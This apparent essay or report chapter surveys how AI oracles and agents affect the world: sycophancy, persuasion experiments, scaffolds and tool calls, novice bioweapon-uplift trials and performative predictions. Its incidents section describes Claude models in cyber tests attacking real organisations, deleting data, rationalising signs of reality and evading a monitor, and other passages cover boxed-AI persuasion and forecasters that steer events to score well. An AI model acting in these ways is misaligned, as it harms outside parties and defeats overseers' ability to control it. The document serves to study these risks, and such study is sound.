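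Sycophancy does not fit neatly into the categories of deliberate harm, mistakes and misuse. It resembles a mistake, but unlike ordinary mistakes, sycophantic ones consistently match what the user already thinks, which makes them hard for the user to catch. For example, a doctor who hopes that a drug works is least likely to question an answer that supports that hope.

### Delusions and self-harm

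The families suing OpenAI say that its chatbot's agreement with users contributed to delusions and suicides. Psychiatrists have also described patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots that agreed with them. We can't tell from these cases how often this happens, or whether a particular patient would have fallen ill anyway.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With hundreds of millions of users, the first figure amounts to more than a million people a week. The estimate shows how many people a bad answer could reach, but not that ChatGPT made them suicidal. American government surveys find that about one adult in twenty seriously considers suicide each year, so any service with that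 many users will hear from many people in crisis.

People who use chatbots heavily tend to have poorer wellbeing, but it is hard to tell which causes which. In a four-week trial of 981 people that Cathy Fang and colleagues published in 2025, participants who chose to spend more time with a chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more and to see other people less. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the type of conversation, but not the amount of use. Chatbots may make people lonely, or lonely people may turn to chatbots, and both could easily be true. Cause and effect are even harder to separate in psychosis, because someone in the early stages may stop sleeping and spend whole nights typing.

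The causal evidence on whether chatbots worsen delusions is still indirect. The conspiracy experiments show that a chatbot can strengthen a false belief in an ordinary, undecided adult, and Cheng's team showed that flattery changes how people judge a quarrel. Both findings make it plausible that a chatbot could worsen a delusion, but neither shows how often this happens. An experiment that assigned vulnerable people to months of flattery would settle the question, but no ethics board should allow it. Researchers might learn more by comparing users' health before and after a company makes its model less agreeable.

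### Persuasion in ordinary life

In most persuasion experiments, researchers chose the subject and paid people to sit through the conversation. Participants who talked about elections also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how far the results apply to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that they don't apply, because every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, yet there is no evidence that the models persuade people outside experiments.

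*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) is the best test of this objection. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants kept an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

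Eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). A single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that if the payment had been on a ballot, the quiet method would have moved about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%. For comparison, conversations arguing against conspiracy theories have reduced belief in them by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

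Part of the reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But rarity doesn't explain everything, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. A few sentences in passing may be too weak to change minds. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which would be costly for a company that tried this on its customers.

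Persuasive text also has to compete with other text. In most experiments people heard only one side, but in an election campaign both sides could use the same models, and their efforts might partly cancel out. In the conspiracy experiments, for example, a second conversation undid the first. There is less evidence that people will discount what a machine tells them. Labels and warnings hardly protected the book buyers, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

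So the sceptics have a strong case about elections. Simon (2026) seems right, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that influence in the real world may be harder than persuasion in a study. The sceptics' case is weaker for an oracle. The chatbot in the eight-week study had to work its subject into conversations about other things, but a doctor who asks an oracle about a drug has already raised the subject, wants an answer and intends to use it. The book buyers had also asked for a recommendation, and hidden steering nearly doubled the share who chose a sponsored title.

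### What the results say about more capable systems

These experiments show that text alone can change opinions and prompt small actions, and more capable systems can presumably do at least as much. The experiments don't establish an upper limit, but parts of them are reassuring. If each tenfold increase in computing power really adds only 1.6 points, size alone will not soon produce an irresistible persuader. The AI tied with the coached debaters at human speed, which suggests that its wins came from supplying more material and not from some new way of controlling people. There may also be limits to how far anybody's mind can be changed in ten minutes.

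But the trend comes from models that were all given roughly the same task of arguing an assigned position in one short conversation. A much more capable system with its own goals could choose whom to persuade and when, and could spend months earning trust first. It could also mislead people with true statements by leaving out the ones that mattered. We can learn little about these abilities by measuring present models. Human history doesn't help much either, because no individual human persuader in the 2026 contest did reliably better than the AI. That leaves no stronger human example to extrapolate from.

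Averages can also mislead because people vary a great deal, and a confined AI might need to persuade only one operator, while a campaign needs to persuade thousands of voters. When GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories without its safeguards, beliefs shifted by 12 points on average, but 16% of people shifted by at least 40. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in a few private text conversations and persuaded some of the people guarding it to let it out, but he kept the transcripts secret, so the evidence is anecdotal.

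An oracle might not need to argue to change what people believe. Most of these experiments measured how far an AI could shift existing opinions, whereas people consult an oracle about things they don't know. A doctor who has seen the oracle give the right answer a hundred times will probably accept a false probability of 0.9 without persuasion. The eight-week study came closest to testing this kind of trust, but participants had only four weeks to develop it, and the later attempt to influence them was on a subject few of them had asked about.

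## Plans, instructions and code that others carry out

An instruction has no effect until a person or a program carries it out. A doctor who trusts an oracle's answer about a drug acts on it by writing a prescription. A computer program can also carry out what an AI writes, with no persuasion needed.

### How text becomes an action

A language model produces only text, even when it seems to book a flight or delete a file. Ordinary program code around the model, which engineers call a scaffold, feeds it inputs and carries out actions based on its outputs. A tool call is output that specifies something for the scaffold to run.

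Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to delete the old drafts on her computer. The scaffold sends the model her request, a list of the available tools and the format for using each one. One tool runs commands in a terminal, where people control a computer by typing. The model generates its reply the same way it would generate a poem. The reply contains, in the right format, that tool's name and the command `rm -r drafts`, which on many computers deletes the folder "drafts" and everything in it.

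At this point the folder still exists. The scaffold then parses the reply by searching for text in the agreed format and separating the tool's name from the command. It may check the command against a list of forbidden ones or ask the user to approve it. Then it passes the command to the operating system, which deletes the folder. The scaffold adds the result to the model's input as more text, and the model generates another reply. The cycle continues until a reply contains no tool call.

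If the same user had asked a chatbot without tools how to delete a folder, it might have displayed the same twelve characters as part of an explanation, which she could read without losing her drafts. The characters destroy the drafts when a terminal runs them. As with the oracle's 0.9 at the hospital, the effect depends on what receives the output. If she copies the command from the chat window into a terminal, she does by hand what a scaffold does automatically.

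A good place for a safety check is between an output and its execution. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes such a check in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A classifier examines each proposed action before it runs, unless a rule already allows it. If the classifier blocks the action, the model receives the reason as text and can propose something else. After three blocks in a row, the software asks the user. LawZero's proposed check on a probability would also take place before an output is carried out.

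In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), the economics writer Noah Smith argued that language models had no plausible way to end humanity because they only talk, and only when people tell them to. He wrote that a model could tell a person to do things but could not tell a robot. Three years later, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith says he should have confined his argument to chatbots, which are only one use of language models. He had missed that code is also a language, and that models can write and run it from start to finish with little help. His remark about robots was already doubtful in 2023, because a robot follows a program, and a program can take a model's text as input. Google researchers had connected a language model to a kitchen robot this way in 2022.

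### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026 Anthropic found that some of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be sealed off. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must retrieve a secret piece of information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, so commands meant for a simulation ran against other people's computers.

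Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and received. That search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

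The four incidents involved four models and seven test runs, each lasting 10 to 34 hours. In the worst incident, 15 outside systems installed harmful software that Claude Mythos 5 had published, and the model got into a real security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's, copied its users' data and deleted records. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal in such tests, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

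In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September, it had changed its view, and it now says it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It blames both the configuration mistake and two kinds of misalignment. The first is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The second is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

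This harsher judgement rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through a transcript after changing what it had seen. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it had a replica of the whole thing. It stopped its attack when it realised its mistake, but in most of the reruns it carried on.

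Anthropic calls the incidents serious, but found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide anything. The models were trying to do what the testers had asked, but they explained away signs that they should stop.

A command for a simulated machine looks the same as a command for a real one, so neither the models nor the testers could tell from the output where the exercise ended. During training, Mythos 5 wrote that paying for a ticket with a colleague's card might be financial misuse, then paid anyway because it believed it was in a sandbox. It was right, so nobody lost money, but the same text sent to a live payment system would have charged a real person. Anthropic suspects that training in so many simulations may have made its models too ready to conclude that they are in one.

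The replies the models got from other computers mostly indicated that they were on the real internet, and were better evidence than the models' own output. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 some of these replies one at a time, the copies were much more likely to recognise them as real. The testers could also have checked the network connection, which would have been more reliable than reading the transcripts. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written claims about a simulation misled the monitor too. When researchers removed the written reasoning, the figure rose to about 50%. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because the research model's work closely resembled an ordinary exercise.

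The problem also occurs when testers know the connection is open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

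Newer models seem to behave better, though not reliably. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how to interpret the lower figure, because the newer models acted harmfully only after saying they were in a simulation, which this time was true.

### Plans for people to carry out

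One way to avoid such accidents is to let the AI propose actions and leave people to carry them out. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He thought the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AI, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

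His example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The software has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to bring anything about.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes the action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. He argued that programmers could separate the two steps in practically all software, so they could build an extremely intelligent tool by not writing the part that executes the action. He also distinguished such a tool from an oracle imagined as a hostile agent in a box, because a tool would have no wishes that the box could frustrate.

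Tool calls support Karnofsky's point about separation. A developer can make a scaffold print each command instead of running it, without changing the model. But the developer can reverse this in a few minutes, and so can a customer with access to the output. Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI. Companies now routinely sell models as agents instead, largely because customers will pay to have work done for them.

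Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the charity, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He called Karnofsky's proposal a planning oracle and argued that it sounds simple only because describing it in English hides the difficult parts. A system that shows people good plans has to work out what they want, predict what each plan would do, search for a good one and then explain it. Each step can go wrong. A planner can't check every possible plan for a hard problem, so what it finds depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wanted.

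Explaining an AI's recommendation is particularly difficult. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full answer is a search through billions of continuations. Yudkowsky also imagined an oracle that proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer. People could not work out whether the protein would fold into the promised shape, so they would have to trust the answer without checking it.

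Designers might respond by rewarding the AI for plans that people understand, or for plans that leave people with accurate beliefs about the consequences. Yudkowsky repeated a reader's example of how this could fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and ends his life. The prediction was accurate, the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing, so the plan gets a perfect score. Yudkowsky calls telling a machine to make suggestions and not do anything "just more English" until somebody turns it into mathematics that rules out such results.

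In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a superintelligent planner would be unlikely to propose something as plain as "kill all humans". Its plan would more likely be a long series of steps, such as funding a laboratory, emailing a politician and typing a sequence of commands. People would have to judge the plan by the AI's own summary. If the designers score summaries by whether people later agree that they were good, a plan that ends by changing people's minds will score well. Defining a good summary therefore raises the same problem as giving an agent good goals.

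A reader of Armstrong's post objected that a tool doesn't try to get its plans adopted, but only reports which plan would score highest. This seems to me the central disagreement, and it depends on what the score measures.

A program that scores plans by the results of displaying them can give a misleading summary a high score, because the reader's reaction is one of those results. If the program instead scores plans by how good they would be once carried out, looking attractive does not raise a bad plan's score. Karnofsky was describing this second kind of program, while Armstrong and Yudkowsky doubted anyone could be sure of building it.

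### When nobody can evaluate the plan

Reviewing an AI's plans makes the approved ones safer only if the reviewer can tell harmful plans from harmless ones. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 plans, 10 of which would do serious harm. A reviewer who recognises and rejects nine of the harmful plans lets one through. A reviewer who can't tell the difference, but cautiously rejects half of all the plans, approves 500, of which about five are harmful. That is one in a hundred, the same proportion as with no review, so the second reviewer has reduced the harm only by making less use of the AI.

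People can sometimes test a plan that they can't follow. Chemists could make a little of Yudkowsky's protein and examine its shape, and doctors could then try it on animals and a few volunteers. But testing a plan means carrying out part of it, so this works only if problems show up while the stakes are still small. A drug that causes harm only after twenty years, for example, might pass its trials.

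Carrying out a plan slowly also gives people chances to stop. Armstrong acknowledges this advantage with the example of a plan to kill people one after another. An agent could simply begin, whereas humans helping a tool AI would become suspicious after the first deaths, however well the AI had disguised the plan. He argues, however, that if the AI takes into account that people may stop, the plans that score best will be those that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

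Displaying a plan differs from executing it when people can judge the plan, test it easily or stop in time. A driver using Google Maps can do all three. If people can do none of these and follow the plan anyway, displaying it has the same effect as executing it, only later.

### The objection that an AI has no body

Some sceptics accept that people and programs can act on an AI's words but doubt that it could get enough help to do much damage. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that power over the physical world takes workers, infrastructure and natural resources as well as intelligence. The physicist Leo Szilard saw that an atomic bomb was possible, but he couldn't build one alone. The American government needed tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars to do it, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how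 to use the bomb.

Lee also doubted that persuasion would be enough. An AI might trick some gullible people into sending it money, but a large project would need helpers who worked for months or years and kept it secret from their families. People give that sort of loyalty to friends they have met in person, and an AI cannot meet them. The AI would also need human workers to repair the power lines and data centres it runs on, so it could not safely get rid of those workers.

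*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that crime bosses have run their organisations from prison. An AI could get people to help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking. With internet access it could do whatever a remote worker or hacker can do, and it could control robots. The supplement notes that when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, though the model had done nothing to organise them. It also mentions the hundreds of people who turned up in Dublin in 2024 for a Halloween parade that did not exist, after reading about it in AI-written text. Humans ran the website that published the announcement, so the incident is better evidence of what false text can do than of what an AI can arrange.

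The 2026 incidents provide firmer evidence on some of these points. A scaffold kept some of those runs going for more than a day by feeding results back to the model, which weakens an objection sceptics could have raised in 2023, that a model does nothing between questions. When Mythos 5 tried and failed to get money for a service it needed, it found a free alternative. Fifteen systems installed its software, and this required neither loyalty to Mythos 5 nor knowledge that it existed.

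Lee's strongest points still hold, because none of those incidents resembles a conspiracy sustained for years, and data centres still need human staff. But he was arguing about whether an AI could take over the world, and causing harm takes much less than that. The people who help also don't have to be conspirators. A clerk can approve a payment, or a driver can deliver a parcel, without knowing what it contributes to. Lee recommended keeping people in control of physical infrastructure and disconnecting the most critical systems from the internet. This would limit what an AI could accomplish even with willing helpers.

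### Instructions in the hands of novices

In the 2023 essay, Smith also argued that a chatbot would make little difference to terrorists trying to learn to make weapons, because it could only repeat published information and people already had search engines. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in a real laboratory by comparing novices who could use AI models and the internet with novices who could use only the internet.

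The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that represent stages in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

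The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did, compared with five of the 76 without it. This difference is far too small to show that AI helped or hindered them, but the low success rates surprised both the researchers and the forecasters.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
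| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Other results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a moderate disadvantage to a 2.6-fold improvement.

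Much of the difficulty seems to have been turning text into skilled work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. The models also made mistakes that a novice would struggle to notice, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Participants with AI found it less helpful as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

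The results do not directly measure the danger. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and materials and tested the stages separately, so completing every task would not show that someone could run such a project alone. On the other hand, people may get better at using AI, and the models have improved. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, according to one of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He considers the result informative, partly because it led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. But the trial covers only novices, and nobody has run a comparable one on whether AI helps teams of experts design something new.

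Developers' assessments of newer models are more worrying. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not as having crossed its higher threshold, for new ones. The company calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thinks the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic gives the later Mythos 5.1 the same rating, with some uncertainty. It says the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

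These ratings don't contradict the trial, because they are the company's judgements, while the trial measured what people did with older models. Anthropic acted on its concern by blocking almost all biology questions when it released Claude Fable 5, even though this made the model less useful to its customers. The company says it did so because researchers and attackers can ask for much the same information, and a skilled attacker can make a dangerous request look like ordinary research.

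## Predictions that change what they predict

An AI that outputs only probabilities, not plans, code or arguments, is about as restricted as a useful system can be. But people act on probabilities, and their actions sometimes change the chance of the predicted event. If a newspaper reports a 90% chance of a run on a bank, worried customers may withdraw their money and start one.

A performative prediction is one whose announcement makes the predicted event more or less likely. This effect can be welcome. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a car's collision alarm. The alarm predicts a crash, the driver brakes, and the prediction turns out false, which is the purpose of the alarm. Many other predictions have no such effect. An oracle's prediction about a drug's chemistry does not change that chemistry, although it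 does affect how many patients take the drug.

A self-consistent prediction is one that is still correct after people have read it and reacted to it. For a probability p, the condition is

P(event, given that the oracle announces p) = p.

Social scientists argued about public predictions well before AI became a concern. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the debate to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that correct public forecasts of social events were impossible. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by proving that a correct public prediction exists as long as people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast.

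For a single probability, the proof can be shown on a graph with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. The curve starts at or above 0 on the left and ends at or below 1 on the right, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal line where the two probabilities are equal. It may meet that line several times, in which case any of several different forecasts would come true if announced.

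### A start-up with three true forecasts

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. A high forecast brings in money and makes everyone work harder, while a low one drives people away. Heitzig supposes that if the oracle announces a chance of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, that becomes the true chance.

The answer of 0.8 is unstable. If the oracle announces a slightly lower number, the actual chance will be lower still, and repeatedly updating the forecast would bring it down to 0.1. Starting slightly above 0.8 would instead bring it up to 0.9. The answers 0.1 and 0.9 are stable because forecasts that start near them move towards them.

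All three answers are honest and accurate, so an AI instructed to "tell the truth" could give the founder any of them, even though the choice largely determines whether her company survives.

### What a good score rewards

Developers could leave this choice to the training score. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting their true expectation, provided the report does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes the report has no such effect, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

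A common proper scoring rule is squared error, where lower is better. Count success as 1 and failure as 0, and take the square of the difference between the forecast and the result. If the oracle announces p and the chance of success really is p, the expected error is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This comes to 0.09 for an answer of 0.1, 0.16 for 0.8 and 0.09 for 0.9. The score therefore penalizes 0.8 because an event with an 80% chance is harder to predict than one with a 90% chance, even though all three answers are equally honest. It also ranks 0.1 and 0.9 exactly equal, although one probably ruins the company and the other probably saves it.

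A small change would break the tie. If the lowest self-consistent answer were 0.05, its expected error would be 0.0475. A predictor that minimised expected error would then choose 0.05 and probable failure over 0.9 and probable success, regardless of the founder's interests.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this preference for extremes holds under any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one where only the true expectation earns the best score. Under such a rule, a self-consistent answer that lies between others never scores best.

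More troublingly, they also proved that the best-scoring answer is usually not self-consistent. Heitzig's formula for how the founder and her investors react shows how this happens.

| Announced chance of success | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

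The lowest errors come from announcing that success is impossible or certain. Both statements are false, but each makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers the error by more than the exaggeration raises it. Even a small exaggeration helps. Moving the forecast from 0.1 to 0.09 lowers the expected error from 0.090 to about 0.086. For a small misstatement, the gain in predictability is roughly proportional to its size, while the penalty is proportional to the square of its size and is therefore much smaller.

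Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts the chance of a bank run. Under their formula for how readers react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each match the chance of a run after the forecast is published. But the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 100%. Publishing it makes the chance of a run 94.6%, for an expected error of 0.054, while the lowest expected error for a reassuring forecast is about 0.078. A predictor that sought the best score would therefore push the bank towards collapse, although its objective includes nothing about banks. With a slightly different formula for readers' reactions, the same objective would favour a reassuring forecast.

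Unlike the oracle that promotes a worthless drug, this predictor aims only for a good score, which it can get by steering events. Bengio and colleagues similarly warned in 2025 that an AI that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might benefit from making the world more predictable.

### Better scoring rules

A better scoring rule can solve part of the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a designer can choose a rule that keeps the best-scoring answer as close to self-consistent as desired, if the question has two possible outcomes and there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects events.

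However, the rule has to penalise the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and this imbalance grows exponentially as the designer demands more accuracy. A person paid under such a rule might earn millions for precise forecasts near two thirds and a few cents for those near one half. An AI trained under it might learn to forecast well only at the probabilities where the rule penalises mistakes heavily. Even then, the rule would favour the highest or the lowest self-consistent answer. For questions with more than two outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

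*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers a more hopeful result, a simple class of scoring rules that remove the incentive to manipulate. But the result applies to yes-or-no questions in a model that includes audits, and Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it assumes particular forms of influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using squared error and randomly generated reactions, to see how large the errors might be. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it produced, on a scale where the largest possible distance is about 1.4. Errors of that size would often be tolerable in ordinary forecasting, but they are less reassuring about safety, because a nearly accurate forecast can still have pushed events towards the wrong outcome.

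### Whether training finds the incentive

A system may never learn to exploit an incentive, even when doing so would improve its score. Krueger and colleagues built small tests to see when learning programs exploit such incentives. In one test, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best forecast for each was zero. But if it forecast more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other stopped varying in the next round and became easy to predict. A program could therefore get a better score later by accepting a worse one now.

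Programs trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this opportunity. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the false forecast. The researchers scored each prediction as before, but the replacement step could favour programs whose earlier forecasts had made their surroundings easier to predict.

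A similar pattern appeared in a simulated news site, where a program predicted which article each visitor would click. Showing an article increased the visitor's interest in its subject, and visitors who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed visitors' interests more and the mix of visitors faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of visitor remained. These extra changes appeared only with programs that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weak predictors could not exploit the effect.

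Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so it does not measure how much real news sites change their readers. It does show that a developer can introduce steering by accident while trying to improve accuracy. To prevent this, the researchers tried moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that no program benefited from its own influence. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

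Developers can also reach a self-consistent forecast without rewarding the system for choosing one such forecast over another. In one method that Oesterheld and colleagues discuss, a system makes a forecast, developers observe how people react, and the system then learns to predict that reaction as though it were fixed. After enough repetitions, the system often reaches a forecast that comes true. In the start-up example, a first forecast of 0.4 would lead to 0.31, then 0.23, 0.17 and 0.14, and eventually to 0.1. A first forecast of 0.85 would lead to 0.9. This method is an improvement because it doesn't select failure for scoring well, but whether the company fails now depends on an arbitrary first forecast.

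### Paying only for answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle is a more radical remedy. It earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it predicts what would happen if nobody read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, along with the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of permitted answers. They deliberately assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and could display at least one message that would persuade people to release it.

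Suppose a user asks the oracle for a company's profit next year, F. The oracle produces an answer, o, and a random process then determines what happens to that answer.

1. Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards does the user read the answer.
2. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone for good. An automatic process waits for the real profit, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

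Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

R = I_E × S(F, o).

Here E is the event that the system erases the answer unread. I_E equals 1 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, such as the negative of the squared difference between F and o.

Because the reward is multiplied by I_E, the oracle can get a reward only in the erased case, where nobody sees its answer and the answer therefore cannot influence the profit. The assumption behind proper scoring rules holds again, and the best answer is the expected profit if nobody reads the forecast. The oracle gets no reward for a message that persuades someone to release it, because the reward is zero whenever someone reads the message. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by drawing the causes of the reward as a diagram. The state of the actual world no longer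 affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a simple version on 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people did see it, the profit became

0.7F + 0.6o,

where F is now the profit the company would have made without a forecast. Investors and customers thus made good forecasts partly come true. The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from the erased cases.

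Its error in those cases fell to zero, as the design intends, but its published forecasts were still wrong. Suppose a company would make 6 without a forecast. The trained oracle predicts 6, people read this, and the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Announcing 7.8 would also have been wrong, because the company would then have made 8.88. The only forecast that would come true once published is 10.5, the solution to o = 4.2 + 0.6o. Even after perfect training, the oracle's published forecasts are too low by 30% of what the company would have made without a forecast.

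### What the counterfactual oracle gives up

The most obvious drawback of a counterfactual oracle is that its answer can be inaccurate once people use it. The design removes the oracle's reason to choose an answer for its effects, but the answer still has effects. In Heitzig's start-up example, the chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer. A counterfactual oracle would therefore announce 0.4, and the founder's chance would drop to 0.31.

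The design also requires people to do without some answers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the oracle as alternating between a "read mode" and a "reward mode", and it learns only in the reward mode, when its answer is erased. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, users must ask about 100,000 questions for the oracle to learn from 1,000 of them. Erasing more answers would speed up learning but make the oracle less useful.

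Someone also has to find out the right answer when nobody has read the oracle's answer. This is easy for a share price, which the automatic process can look up a week later. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that it is harder for a question like whether a medical treatment will work. After an erasure, doctors would have to test the treatment without knowing whether the oracle had predicted success or disaster. The automatic scoring process must also be secure, because an oracle that could tamper with it could earn rewards without being right.

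The design also requires that users not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If they do, the first oracle's best answer is a prediction of a world in which people have read the second one's answer, and the two oracles' forecasts depend on each other again. The later version of the design described in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) has the same difficulty. Its oracle plans as if people always saw a blank screen, but this helps less if people who see a blank screen routinely consult another machine.

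### Whether the unread world is the right one

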